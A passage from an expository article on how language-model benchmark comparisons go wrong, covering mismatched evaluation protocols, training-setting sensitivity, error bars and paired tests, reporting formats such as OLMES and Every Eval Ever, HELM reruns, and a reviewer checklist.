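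| Lettered options | No | No | Unclear | No | No | Yes | Last three models and Llama 2 13B only |

Llama 2 7B has six published scores, ranging from 43.2 to 53.7. Differences in protocol may explain the gaps. The leaderboard and the Llama 2 paper both scored each option separately and divided the score by the option's length in characters, but the leaderboard's prompt had 25 solved examples and the paper's had none. The four models with scores in both did 5 to 10 points better on the leaderboard. The OLMo paper also used no solved examples, but it corrected for the probability of each answer without the question, and its scores are about 3 to 5 points above the Llama 2 paper's. Lettered options explain most of the remaining gaps, including the 18 points between Llama 3 8B's two scores. The sources don't fully document their protocols, so other differences may have contributed.

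These gaps change the comparison between models. Llama 3 8B leads Llama 2 13B by 0.8 points on the leaderboard (60.2 against 59.4) and by 11 points in the Llama 3 documentation (78.6 against 67.6). Mixing sources can reverse a ranking, as the first section showed. Mistral 7B's score in Mistral's paper (55.5) is 12 points below Llama 2 13B's score in the Llama 3 documentation (67.6). But under OLMES, which used lettered options for both models, Mistral 7B leads by 11 points.

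The Falcon paper most likely compares its team's own results for Falcon with scores copied from the Llama 2 paper. Its scores for the two Llama 2 models match those in the Llama 2 paper to the decimal. If the two teams had used the same protocol, their scores for Falcon 7B should also match, but the Falcon paper reports 44.5 and the Llama 2 paper 42.4. Falcon 7B trails Llama 2 7B by 1.4 points in the Falcon paper, compared with 3.5 under Meta's protocol.

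Gu and colleagues conclude that comparing a new model with published results is flawed unless the earlier work described its whole setup and the new work follows that setup. Not every detail has to match, though. They tested five models on three benchmarks with small changes to the prompt and solved examples in OLMES. The average score over the original and three variants was always within 1.4 points of the original score.

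### Trying to recover a missing protocol

If the earlier work didn't describe its setup, a team might try to infer it by finding a protocol that gives the published score. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024) had this problem with GSM8K. It tested whether encouraging phrases such as "This will be fun!" in the system message improve a model's mathematics, and compared the results with the developers' published scores, including Meta's 29% for Llama 2 13B.

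Their prompts included four solved examples. When the model had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, it scored 7% on the first 100 test questions, and none of 60 system messages raised this above 8%. With step-by-step reasoning and no system message, it scored 47% on the same questions. They then had the model optimise its own prompt. The optimised prompt scored 40% on the 100 questions used for the optimisation and 46% on the first 100. They compared the average, 43%, with Meta's 29%. Together, the two sets of questions make up about 15% of the test set.

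The small number of questions can't explain the gaps between 29% and either 7% or 43%. Meta hadn't published its prompt, so Battle and Gollapudi could only speculate about the cause. Meta might have used different solved examples, a different request for reasoning or a different rule for extracting answers. The models may also have differed, since Battle and Gollapudi ran the chat version of Llama 2 and Meta's figure may be for the base model.

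The choice of questions also seems to matter. Battle and Gollapudi's best hand-written prompt scored 47% on the first 100 questions of the test set and 25% on 100 questions near the end. Someone trying to reproduce 29% could therefore come close by choosing a different part of the test set, without following Meta's protocol any more closely.

A matching score can be a coincidence. Battle and Gollapudi got 61% for Llama 2 70B, close to Meta's 57%, but a similar procedure missed the 13B model's score by 14 points. Similarly, in the ARC-Challenge table, the leaderboard and the Llama 3 documentation nearly agree on Llama 2 7B but not on Llama 3 8B. A team that believes it has recovered a protocol should check it on at least two models of different strength.

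Until someone recovers the protocol behind the published score of 29%, that score is a poor baseline for anyone who tunes Llama 2 13B further. A tuned model that scored 40% with a step-by-step prompt like Battle and Gollapudi's would seem to have gained 11 points, but their results suggest that the original model would also score at least 40% with that prompt.

### Treating every model alike

A team that runs the other models itself avoids mismatched protocols, but the comparison can still be unfair if the team takes more care with its own model. For example, if it tries ten prompts on its own model and only one on a rival, reporting the best result inflates its own model's score, just as reporting the best of ten checkpoints would.

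Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found signs that research on reasoning underreports how well models perform before training. They examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, several of which reported surprising gains from random rewards, a single training example or the model's own confidence. Most of the papers gave the original model a score well below the one from its developers or from standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the original model's score under proper evaluation.

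*Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, an account of the same analysis, explains that better evaluation of the original model could produce the same gains without training. This requires only the right prompt format, better answer extraction, the recommended temperature and some solved examples. The training may have taught the models little more than the format the evaluation expected, as Kung and Peng found with instruction tuning.

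Published scores are useful even to a team that reruns every evaluation. If the team's score for a rival model is far below the one the model's developers published, the team should look for a fault in its own setup before claiming that its model is better. The published score may also be too high, and the team can read some of the rival's failed answers to find out which score is wrong.

The main results table for Tülu 3 mixes measured scores with copied and estimated ones. Lambert and colleagues ran most of the rival models themselves. In six cases where a closed model had serious formatting errors or they had no score for it, they copied two scores from Anthropic's model cards and estimated four statistically from the other scores in the table. Symbols mark all six, but the estimates still count towards the models' averages. Two of GPT-4o mini's 12 scores are estimates, and Tülu 3 70B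 leads it by 6.6 points with them and 5.8 without them.

A single failed benchmark can have a larger effect. Qwen 2.5 72B scores 34.2 on DROP, a reading test, while the 7B version scores 54.4. Lambert and colleagues note that many of the lowest scores come from models that made repetitive errors or didn't follow the format of the solved examples, and the 72B model's score is probably one of these. Tülu 3 70B scores 74.3 on DROP and leads Qwen 2.5 72B by 3.4 points on the published average. Without DROP, Tülu averages 76.4 and Qwen 76.3, so almost all of the lead depends on whether a formatting failure should count as a failure to read.

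Some papers compare models on different sets of questions. Of the 212 papers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Balloccu and colleagues reviewed, 111 compared these models with an open model or another method. Of those, 88 (79%) tested the models on different amounts of data. The share was no lower among peer-reviewed papers (34 of 40) than among preprints (54 of 71). The 88 papers typically tested ChatGPT on a random sample and the other models on the whole benchmark. Many of the samples had only 10 to 50 questions.

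A random sample gives a noisier score but doesn't favour either model, so these 88 comparisons aren't necessarily biased. But Balloccu and colleagues calculate that with ten questions, two models of moderate ability would have to differ by more than 30 points for the result to be statistically significant. A non-random sample, such as the first 50 questions, can also be easier or harder than the rest. The 79% figure counts only differences in the amount of data, so some of the other 23 comparisons may have used different prompts or settings for each model.

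If a closed model is too expensive to run on the whole benchmark, the team can report two results for each of the other models, one on the whole benchmark and one on the questions the closed model answered. Only the second is comparable with the closed model's result.

### When the winner depends on the training settings

Much instruction-tuning research compares datasets rather than finished models. Researchers train the same base model on each dataset and judge the data by the resulting models, so the training settings are part of the protocol. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, found that researchers choose these settings in very different ways and seldom justify them.

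They collected the settings that papers had used to tune three base models on 1,000 general-purpose examples. An epoch is one pass through the training data, the learning rate controls how much each update changes the model, and the batch size is the number of examples used for each update.

| Base model | Configurations | Epochs | Learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10 | 3 to 15 | 0.00001 to 0.00005 | 8 to 128 |
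| Llama 2 13B | 5 | 3 to 15 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 16 to 128 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 3 to 15 | 0.000002 to 0.00005 | 32 to 128 |

Papers that describe their models as Llama 2 7B tuned on 1,000 examples for three epochs have used different batch sizes. A batch size of 128 gives about 23 updates, while a batch size of 8 gives 375. Four of the ten configurations for this model also omit the learning rate schedule, which sets how the learning rate changes during training.

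Moon and colleagues then tested whether such choices can change a conclusion. They compared two datasets of 1,000 examples each. People carefully selected LIMA's examples for quality and diversity, while Alpaca-Longest contains the longest entries in Alpaca's training data. The paper that introduced Alpaca-Longest had reported that it produced a better model than LIMA.

Moon and colleagues chose two common values for each of four training settings (the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size and the number of epochs), which gives 16 combinations. For each combination, they trained Llama 2 7B once on LIMA and once on Alpaca-Longest, and had GPT-4o compare the two models' answers, in random order, on three sets of prompts. Alpaca-Longest won on all three sets with five of the combinations, and LIMA did so with two others. A paper that used any one of these seven combinations could have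 reported a consistent winner. Every comparison used the same settings for both datasets, so equal treatment doesn't by itself guarantee a reliable conclusion.

The settings had a large effect even when the data stayed the same. On the 180 prompts of the Koala benchmark, the LIMA model trained with the first combination won 146 comparisons against the one trained with the twelfth, lost 27 and tied 7, a win rate of 83%. If two teams had trained on different datasets, one using the first combination and the other the twelfth, they could easily have mistaken the effect of the settings for a difference in data quality.

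Moon and colleagues propose trying a range of training settings for each dataset and comparing the best models that result. They argue that training data is meant to produce a good model, so the fairest measure of a dataset is the best model it can produce. The best combinations for Llama 2 7B used 15 epochs, while seven of the ten configurations in their survey used three. Much published work may therefore have compared undertrained models. For teams that can't run a search, they suggest using the best settings they found or an established configuration, such as the one from the LIMA paper, and justifying the choice.

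The winner changed with the settings, but at the best settings Alpaca-Longest still came out ahead, as it did in the original paper. The abstract's claim that arbitrary settings "can make any arbitrary conclusion" is therefore too strong.

One difficulty with the remedy is that the best setting can be hard to identify. For LIMA, one of the two best combinations beat the first combination by only 89 to 83 on Koala, which could easily be chance. For Alpaca-Longest, it won by 100 to 73, which is at the edge of what chance could produce. The best setting also depends on the base model. With Mistral 7B, the same combination lost to the first by 75 to 93 on LIMA.

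Choosing the best of 16 results also inflates the winning score, just as choosing the best checkpoint or prompt does. A team should therefore pick the settings on one set of prompts and compare the datasets on another, trying the same number of combinations for each dataset. The grading needn't be expensive. Moon and colleagues paid $11.25 to have GPT-4o judge the roughly 5,400 Koala comparisons between settings, though training costs extra. GPT-4o mini would have cost $1.44, but its verdicts correlated with GPT-4o's at only 0.56.

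A search for the best settings shows which dataset does better after tuning, but a different dataset may do better with default settings. Someone who plans to train once with the defaults needs that second comparison. Publishing the results for all 16 combinations would give readers both.

### How large a difference could be chance

Even with identical protocols and well-chosen settings, one model can beat another because the benchmark happens to contain questions that suit it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The score then estimates how well the model would do on the larger set, and statistics can give the likely error in that estimate.

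Suppose a model would answer a share p of the larger set correctly. Its score s on a random question is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the average of s² is also p, so the variance of s is

average of s² − (average of s)² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

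In about 95% of samples, the score will fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. For the difference between models A and B, the variances add if the two scores are independent:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The last stage of Tülu 3's training, reinforcement learning, is a good test case because it targeted three skills with automatic checks. On GSM8K, this stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 84.3 to 87.6. With 1,319 questions, the standard errors are √(0.843 × 0.157 / 1,319), or 1.00 points, and √(0.876 × 0.124 / 1,319), or 0.91 points. The standard error of the difference is √(1.00² + 0.91²), or 1.35 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 2.6 points. The table gives the results for all three benchmarks.

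| Benchmark | Questions | Before | After | Gain | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 3.3 | ±2.6 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 1.7 | ±1.9 |
| IFEval | 541 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 1.3 | ±4.6 |

The GSM8K gain is larger than its margin, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The MATH gain is slightly smaller than its margin. On IFEval, the true change could be anywhere from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 5.9, so the scores alone give almost no evidence that the last stage helped.

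These margins assume that the team ran every question. For IFEval, the published scores can confirm this. A score on 541 prompts must be a whole number divided by 541, which can produce only about 54% of the possible figures with one decimal place. All 18 IFEval scores in the main tables for the 8B and 70B models and their rivals are among those figures, which would be very unlikely with a different number of prompts. This check doesn't work for GSM8K, because 1,319 questions can produce every figure with one decimal place. Even if the team had used a sample of only 1,000 questions, the margin would be 3.0 points and the gain would still exceed it.

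The calculation doesn't cover every source of error. Lambert and colleagues chose the final checkpoint partly by its IFEval and MATH scores, which probably inflated both gains. Retraining the model with another seed could also change the result. The margin doesn't cover differences in protocol either. Llama 3 8B's score of 60.2 on ARC-Challenge has a margin of about 2.8 points with 1,172 questions, yet its other published score is 78.6. A margin of error printed beside a copied baseline can therefore give false confidence.

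Benchmarks with related questions need a larger margin. DROP has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. Miller's remedy, the clustered standard error, adds the products of the errors on questions from the same passage:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j that share a passage. For one Anthropic model, accounting for these pairs raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. IFEval scores have the same problem when computed per instruction instead of per prompt, because one prompt can contain several instructions.

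### Comparing the models question by question

The margins in the table for Tülu 3 are probably too wide, because they treat the two scores as independent. Both versions of the model answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends a paired analysis, which calculates the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences. If r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions, the formula becomes

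SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B)

With a correlation of 0.5, the margin for Tülu 3's gain on GSM8K shrinks from 2.6 points to 1.9, and the margin for its gain on IFEval shrinks from 4.6 to 3.3. This makes the GSM8K gain clearer, but the IFEval gain would exceed its margin only if the correlation were above about 0.92. The two versions are only one training stage apart, so their scores could be highly correlated, but the correlation can't be calculated from the published averages.

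When each answer is either right or wrong, the paired comparison depends on the number of fixes (questions that only the new model gets right) and the number of breaks (questions that only the old model gets right). The difference in accuracy over n questions is (fixes − breaks) / n. In a 20-question example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), both methods are right on seven questions and both are wrong on four. The new method has eight fixes and one break, so accuracy rises by (8 − 1) / 20, or 35 percentage points.

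McNemar's test calculates whether such a result could be chance. If neither method were better, each of the nine changed answers would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like nine tosses of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as eight to one, in either direction, is 2 × (9 + 1) / 2⁹, or about 4%. The 11 questions on which the methods agree don't enter the calculation. For larger counts, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses an approximation, where b and c are the numbers of fixes and breaks:

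χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The example gives (7 − 1)² / 9 = 4, in line with the exact result.

On IFEval, Tülu 3's scores before and after the last training stage correspond to 439 and 446 correct prompts out of 541, a net gain of seven. Many different changes on individual prompts would give the same two scores. For example, the last stage could have fixed seven wrong answers and broken no correct ones, or fixed 50 and broken 43.

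| Fixes | Breaks | Gain in points | 95% margin | Probability by chance (McNemar, exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 77 | 1.3 | ±4.6 | 64% |
| 47 | 40 | 1.3 | ±3.4 | 52% |
| 12 | 5 | 1.3 | ±1.5 | 14% |
| 7 | 0 | 1.3 | ±1.0 | 2% |

The top row is about what we would expect if the two versions' answers were unrelated, so its margin is the same as in the unpaired calculation. In the bottom row, the last stage made no correct answers wrong, and the gain is statistically significant. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the scores of 81.1 and 82.4 alone, so the analysis needs instance-level outputs. Both versions of the model are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run them to get these outputs.

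Pairing can also lead to a different overall verdict on two models than counting wins would. Miller gives an example with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, and three benchmarks. Dreadnought wins on HumanEval by 3.1 points and on MGSM by 2.7, while Galleon wins on MATH by 2.5. Only Galleon's win is significant, with a paired 95% interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points; the intervals for HumanEval and MGSM both include zero. The MATH difference is significant despite being the smallest because MATH has 5,000 questions, while HumanEval has 164.

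For models that sample their answers, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from randomness in the answers, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the prediction noise, but pairing the models' scores by question can reduce the data noise, because models of similar accuracy tend to succeed on the same questions. Using both methods can let researchers detect differences several times smaller. Miller calculates that if a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, averaging two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of its score by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

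A team can use the same formulas before an evaluation to find out whether a benchmark is large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the 5% level, it needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ²

independent questions, where V is the variance of the difference between the two models on a single question. Miller's example uses V = 1/9 and a difference of 3 points, which requires 969 questions. Detecting a gain of 1.3 points on IFEval, with a correlation of 0.5 between the versions, would take about 7,000 prompts, 13 times as many as IFEval has.

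OLMES uses only 1,000 questions from any benchmark with more than 1,500, because Gu and colleagues expect differences in prompt format and other choices to outweigh the precision gained from more questions. This is reasonable when comparing published scores from different protocols. It is less convincing when a team compares two versions of its own model under one protocol. Much of the variation from the prompt then affects both versions alike, so the number of questions can determine whether a small gain is detectable.

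A paper that can't release its outputs can still print the fixes and breaks for each comparison it makes. If the questions are independent, a reader can calculate the paired margin and McNemar's test from these two counts and the number of questions. The counts don't help a later team that wants to compare a new model with the old ones. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* releases the score of each of its 19 models on every item, so a later team can make a paired comparison with any of them by running only its own model.

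## Publishing a protocol that others can run and check

A later team that wants to add its own model to a question-by-question comparison has to run that model on the same test. Reproducing the test behind Tülu 3 8B's final GSM8K score of 87.6 requires many details, even though the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the model and its evaluation software along with a long paper.

### One score recorded in full

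The prompt for each question is a conversation in Tülu 3's chat template. It starts with eight solved problems, each written as a user's question and a step-by-step reply, and ends with the new question. The model answers with greedy decoding. A program takes the last number in the answer and marks it correct if it exactly matches the reference. With 1,319 questions, a score of 87.6 means 1,155 or 1,156 correct answers.

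| Detail | Value | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples | Eight, as earlier turns of the conversation | Paper |
| Reasoning | Step by step, before the answer | Paper |
| Chat template | Used | Paper |
| Metric | Exact match | Paper |
| Decoding | Greedy | Released software |
| Answer extraction | Last number in the output | Released software |
| Text of the examples and any system message | Set for the task | Released software |
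| Maximum length and stop strings | Set for the task | Released software |
| Software revision, processor and batch size of the original run | Unknown | Neither |
| The model's answer to each question | Unknown | Neither |

A reader with only the paper's four details would know not to compare 87.6 with a zero-shot score, but couldn't reproduce the 87.6. They might cut answers off too early, as the 192-token limit did, or use a different extraction rule. The text of the solved examples also affects extraction. If every example ends with its answer, the model will probably end its responses that way too, and the last number will usually be the right one to extract.

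The details in the last two rows are missing for different reasons. A configuration describes a test that anyone can run, so it doesn't record the machine used for a particular run. The 1,319 answers are too long to print in a paper, but they would fit in a separate file of less than two megabytes of plain text, assuming 200 words each.

### What each form of publication preserves

Researchers can publish a protocol in several forms, which preserve different parts of it.

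| Form | What readers can recover | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the paper | The number of solved examples and the metric | The wording, length limit and extraction rule |
| Prompts in an appendix | The wording | Exact spacing, the chat template and the generation settings |
| A named harness task with its version | The prompt, solved examples, scoring code and defaults | Any settings the team changed for its own run |
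| The team's configuration file | All of that, with the team's changes | What the model wrote |
| Instance-level outputs | Every prompt, answer and score | How to run a new model, unless the settings come with them |

A prompt printed in an appendix may not exactly match the one used, because typesetting can remove line breaks and trailing spaces. These details can matter, since a trailing space made some base models stop without answering.

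The configuration file and the outputs are the most useful pair to publish. A team that has only the configuration can repeat the run but can't tell whether the original went wrong. The outputs let it find errors and apply a new scoring rule, but without the configuration it would have to guess the settings before testing a new model.

### How a harness fixes a task

OLMES refers to both a standard and a piece of software. The standard, by Gu and colleagues, covers multiple-choice tests of base models and leaves how to extract answers and divide prompts into chat messages to future work. The software also contains the evaluation suites for Tülu 3.

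Each task in the software is an entry in a library. The entry for ARC-Challenge, as shown in a copy of the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, specifies the test split, five solved examples from a named list, and a primary metric that appears to be the PMI normalisation the standard prescribes for this benchmark. It also has the label "OLMES-v0.1", so readers can still tell what old scores mean if the standard later changes. Entries can also include detailed settings for the prompt, generation and metric.

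The standard specifies many small choices that rarely appear in papers. For example, the software uses the random seed 1234 when it samples 1,000 questions from a large benchmark. Gu and colleagues chose the solved examples by hand and balanced the correct answer letters to avoid a prompt in which four of the five answers are A. Two line breaks separate the examples, and no input can exceed 2,048 tokens.

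The task entry doesn't include some settings because they belong to the model. Google's Gemma models, for example, need a special token at the start of the prompt, which the evaluator turns on in the command that starts the run. If only one of two people does this, they could get different scores on the same task with the same model, so the command belongs in the record as well.

The LM Evaluation Harness also lets users define tasks in configuration files. Version 0.4.0 added this feature, along with more options for solved examples and answer extraction, according to a copy of the harness's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. If a paper names the harness without a version, readers can't tell whether the software it used predates these changes or the correction to the MMLU code. The harness labels each score with the metric and the extraction filter, so copying the whole label into the paper lets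 readers see which extraction rule produced the score.

The benchmark's name doesn't identify the task either. EvalScope's GSM8K task, in which the model is told to put its final answer in a LaTeX box, is a different test from Tülu 3's. The sample command in EvalScope's documentation also has a line that limits the run to ten questions, with a comment that this line should be removed for a formal evaluation. Anyone who leaves it in will get a GSM8K score in which each question counts for ten percentage points.

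### A common format for results

Each harness saves its results in its own format. Every Eval Ever, the database from Batzner and colleagues, converts them into a common format with five blocks. The last column of the table shows what someone could enter for Tülu 3's GSM8K score using the paper and the released software.

| Block | What it holds | Tülu 3 8B on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the evaluation, and whether the record comes from a document or directly from a run | The model's developer; from a document |
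| Model | The model's name, and the hosted service or local software that ran it | Tülu 3 8B; local software unknown |
| Generation settings | Temperature, maximum length, number of samples, stop strings | Greedy decoding; length limit from the released task |
| Results | The metric, its range, whether higher is better, the score and its uncertainty | Exact match; higher is better; 87.6, with a standard error of 0.9 |
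| Instance-level data | The prompt, output, reference answer, extraction method and score for each question | Empty until someone reruns the test |

A record must have only a source, a model, the name of the evaluation software, and a score with a description of its metric. The generation settings and the instance-level file are optional, so that the database can include old results with unknown settings. An automatic check confirms only that a record has the right form, so a record without a temperature or a prompt can pass.

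Describing how a metric is computed can prevent serious confusion. Perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, is commonly used to measure how much compression degrades a model. For Llama 2 7B, one widely used script gives a perplexity of 5.47 and the LM Evaluation Harness gives 8.79, because the script divides the total prediction error by the number of tokens and the harness divides the same total by the number of words. A reader who saw these figures in two papers, both labelled only "perplexity", could wrongly conclude that one team had damaged the model.

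The database keeps conflicting results. For example, it holds both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores, each with the harness that produced it. Maintainers leave accepted records unchanged and correct a mistake by adding a new record linked to the old one, so earlier analyses remain repeatable.

Conversion can also introduce errors. If the LM Evaluation Harness's log has no numerical score for a question, the converter records a zero and marks the answer incorrect. A logging fault could then look like a wrong answer, so teams should keep their original logs. The harness writes its instance-level file only if the user turns on sample logging, and a team that forgets has to run the evaluation again.

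### Cards for readers

Most readers won't open a database record. Reuel and colleagues designed Evaluation Cards to present such records on a web page, with a plain-language view for policymakers and a detailed one for researchers. The cards first place each score in a hierarchy. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The page then displays four signals.

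| Signal | What it tells the reader | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the basic generation settings are present | Ignores the seed and the hardware |
| Completeness | How many of 28 documentation fields are filled | Measures whether information is present, not whether it is good |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and known risks of the benchmark | Relies on evaluators to describe their own relationship to the developer |
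| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model and benchmark differ by more than 5%, and which settings differ | Uses the same threshold for every benchmark |

The single threshold for comparability is too strict for small benchmarks and too loose for large ones. On AIME'24, with 30 problems, two runs of the same model can easily differ by more than 5% by chance. On MMLU, with 14,042 questions, chance would rarely produce a two-point gap, but a gap of that size usually wouldn't trigger the warning. Readers can still look for an explanation in the list of differing settings.

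Reuel and colleagues give no grades or pass marks and intend the cards to show what is missing without enforcing a standard. This seems wise, since a grade based on these signals would reward developers for filling in fields even if the evaluation were poor.

EvalCards, by Dhar and colleagues, are a separate proposal despite the similar name. Each card briefly summarizes one model's evaluations. It lists the languages and kinds of input tested, and the metric and prompting method for each benchmark score. It also has sections for safety results and outside risk assessments. Dhar and colleagues suggest putting the card where people download the model.

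Dhar and colleagues filled in cards for several models. The card for OLMo 2 7B Instruct has a metric and a prompting method beside every capability score, while the card for Qwen3-4B-Base has many gaps. Qwen said in its launch post that the training data covered 119 languages but did not clearly identify which ones were tested, so Dhar and colleagues had to work out from the benchmarks that 63 were.

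The format has no specific fields for the chat template, generation settings or extraction rule, so even the fuller card isn't enough to rerun a test. The card can also mislead readers about prompting. Dhar and colleagues couldn't tell how Qwen had prompted its model, so they put all the scores in a column headed "Alternative Prompting". Someone who saw only the card would conclude that none of the tests was zero-shot. A column for unknown prompting would fix this.

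The fuller card is less precise than the Qwen card about IFEval. It reports a score of 72.3 for OLMo 2 and gives the metric as "Pass@1", which doesn't identify any of IFEval's four measures. The Qwen card reports 81.2 and specifies strict prompt accuracy. Readers can't tell how much of the nine-point gap, if any, comes from a difference in measures.

### How widely researchers use these formats

By 4 May 2026, Every Eval Ever held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. This is evidence that the format can hold many kinds of results, but not that most evaluators have adopted it. Much of the database consists of results that others had already published elsewhere. About 71% of the evaluation runs come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing papers, and another 12% come from Hugging Face.

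Reuel and colleagues say that work is under way to integrate Evaluation Cards with Hugging Face and that they are in contact with government AI safety institutes, but they report no usage numbers. Dhar and colleagues describe their format as preliminary and have not yet tested it with readers or developers. None of these papers shows whether use grew in the second half of 2026. The share of new model releases whose developers publish such a record themselves would be a better measure of use than the size of a database.

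Teams do use standards that are part of their own software. Ai2's *olmo eval* describes OLMES as the basis for evaluating its open models "from Olmo to Tulu". But this is one organisation using its own standard, and wider use would be stronger evidence.

### Rerunning published HELM results

Batzner and colleagues also tested whether detailed records are enough to reproduce a result. They used Stanford's HELM suite, which publishes its settings and the models' answers. They reran three older models, Pythia-6.9B, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-7B (a later version of LMSYS's chatbot), on 14 of HELM's benchmarks and compared the scores question by question.

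They matched the questions by computing a hash from each prompt and its correct answer. A hash is a short code that changes if any character of the text changes. The matching worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. Scores largely agreed in most of these, but there were three notable problems, including the benchmark where the matching failed.

That benchmark was Entity Matching, in which a model decides whether two product listings describe the same item. The official run and the rerun each had 1,000 questions, numbered the same way, but had no questions in common. HELM builds a table of product pairs and draws a sample with a fixed random seed. A newer version of pandas, a common data-processing library, ordered the rows differently, so the same seed picked different pairs. When Batzner and colleagues installed the older libraries, they got the official questions.

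Anyone who had matched the two runs by question number would have compared answers to unrelated questions. A paired test such as McNemar's would still have produced a result, but a meaningless one.

The second problem affected Pythia on a test of reasoning about facts and rules. The settings specified temperature 0, at most 20 tokens, and a stop at the first line break. In the official run, Pythia's answers began with a line break, so the software cut them to nothing and scored them all zero. In the rerun, the answers had text and some were right. The official run had probably used a hosted copy from the company Together, while the rerun used a local copy. HELM's list of settings, on a page from Stanford NLP, has separate fields for the model and its "deployment", the service that runs it, but the official run had left the deployment field empty.

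Finally, the two runs agreed on only about 92% of scores on WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, for all three models. Here the settings specified temperature 1, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has a probability p of scoring 1 on a question in any run, two runs agree when both score 1 or both score 0:

probability of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The runs will agree about 92% of the time if p is 0.04 on every question, or if the model always gets the same result on 84% of the questions and has an even chance of either result on the rest. The observed rate is therefore compatible with ordinary randomness, but we can't use it to determine how consistent the model is on any particular question.

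The official WikiFact settings specify five answers per question, but the saved file has only one, and the scores for one attempt and for five attempts are identical on every question. The official score was in effect based on one attempt and the rerun's on five. Both configurations specified five, so comparing them would not have revealed the difference.

Some smaller differences remain, mostly for Pythia, and Batzner and colleagues couldn't identify their cause. One possible cause, which Gu and colleagues mention in general terms, is that batch size and processor type can change the outcome when two answers are almost equally likely. The reruns cover only three old models, of which only Vicuna is instruction-tuned, so they don't show how often such differences occur with current models. But they do show that a full list of generation settings isn't enough. A record also needs the text or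 hashes of the questions, the library versions, the service that ran the model, and the raw outputs.

### Arguments against common protocols

A common protocol can favour some models. For example, a strict rule for extracting answers favours models trained on the benchmark's format. OLMES reduces this problem in multiple-choice tests by using whichever formulation suits each model better. Researchers can also report two scores for each model, one under the common protocol and one under the protocol its developers recommend. If the same model leads under both, the choice between them doesn't affect the conclusion.

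A standard can also preserve a bad choice. If the field had permanently adopted the LM Evaluation Harness's MMLU code of January 2023, LLaMA 65B would still score 48.8. Standards therefore need version numbers and a stated reason for each choice, so that others can tell when the reason no longer applies. Gu and colleagues argue that earlier attempts at standardisation failed to spread partly because they didn't justify their choices. Running a few old models under both the old and new versions of a standard shows how much the scores have changed.

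Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that documentation forms duplicate work and that researchers have often ignored them. In their database, the median benchmark has about a tenth of its documentation fields filled. None of the benchmarks links to a plan registered before the evaluation, though all have scores. Their solution is to fill the fields automatically from harness logs and existing documents. This should work well for settings the software already records, such as temperature, but it can't recover the settings behind a score in a launch post or a team's reasons for choosing one prompt over another.

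Publishing instance-level outputs could leak test questions into future training data. For GSM8K this adds little risk, because its questions and answers have been public for years. With a private benchmark, the team can publish each question's identifier, hash and score without its text. Someone who has permission to use the questions can then compute the same hashes and make a paired comparison. For this to work, each hash must cover only the question. The hashes in the HELM records cover the whole prompt, so changing one solved example would change every hash even if the questions stayed the same. Without the text, outsiders can't check for faulty questions or scoring errors, so an independent reviewer should have access to it.

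Companies can change or withdraw a closed model, as they can a closed judge, and then nobody can repeat the run, however good the record is. Others can still rescore the saved outputs, but they can't test the old model on a different prompt. Papers whose main claim depends on a closed model should therefore include at least one model that readers can download.

None of these objections is a good reason to leave the protocol out. A team that thinks the common protocol is unfair can use another, but readers can't judge that decision without knowing what the team did.

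### What a reviewer can check

In an hour, a reviewer can look for the problems most likely to change the conclusion, but can't rerun the evaluation. The checks below start with those that need only the paper.

1. **Find the comparison behind the main claim.** Check whether the authors ran both models themselves or copied one of the scores. If they copied it, ask for evidence that the protocols match.
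2. **Check the questions.** The paper should name the split, the number of questions and any use of the benchmark during development. Both models need to have answered the same questions.
3. **Compare the prompts and settings.** Look for the chat template, solved examples, temperature and length limit for each model. A low score for a well-known model is a reason to look more closely.
4. **Identify the exact metric.** "IFEval accuracy" could mean four different measures, and a HumanEval score needs its number of attempts.
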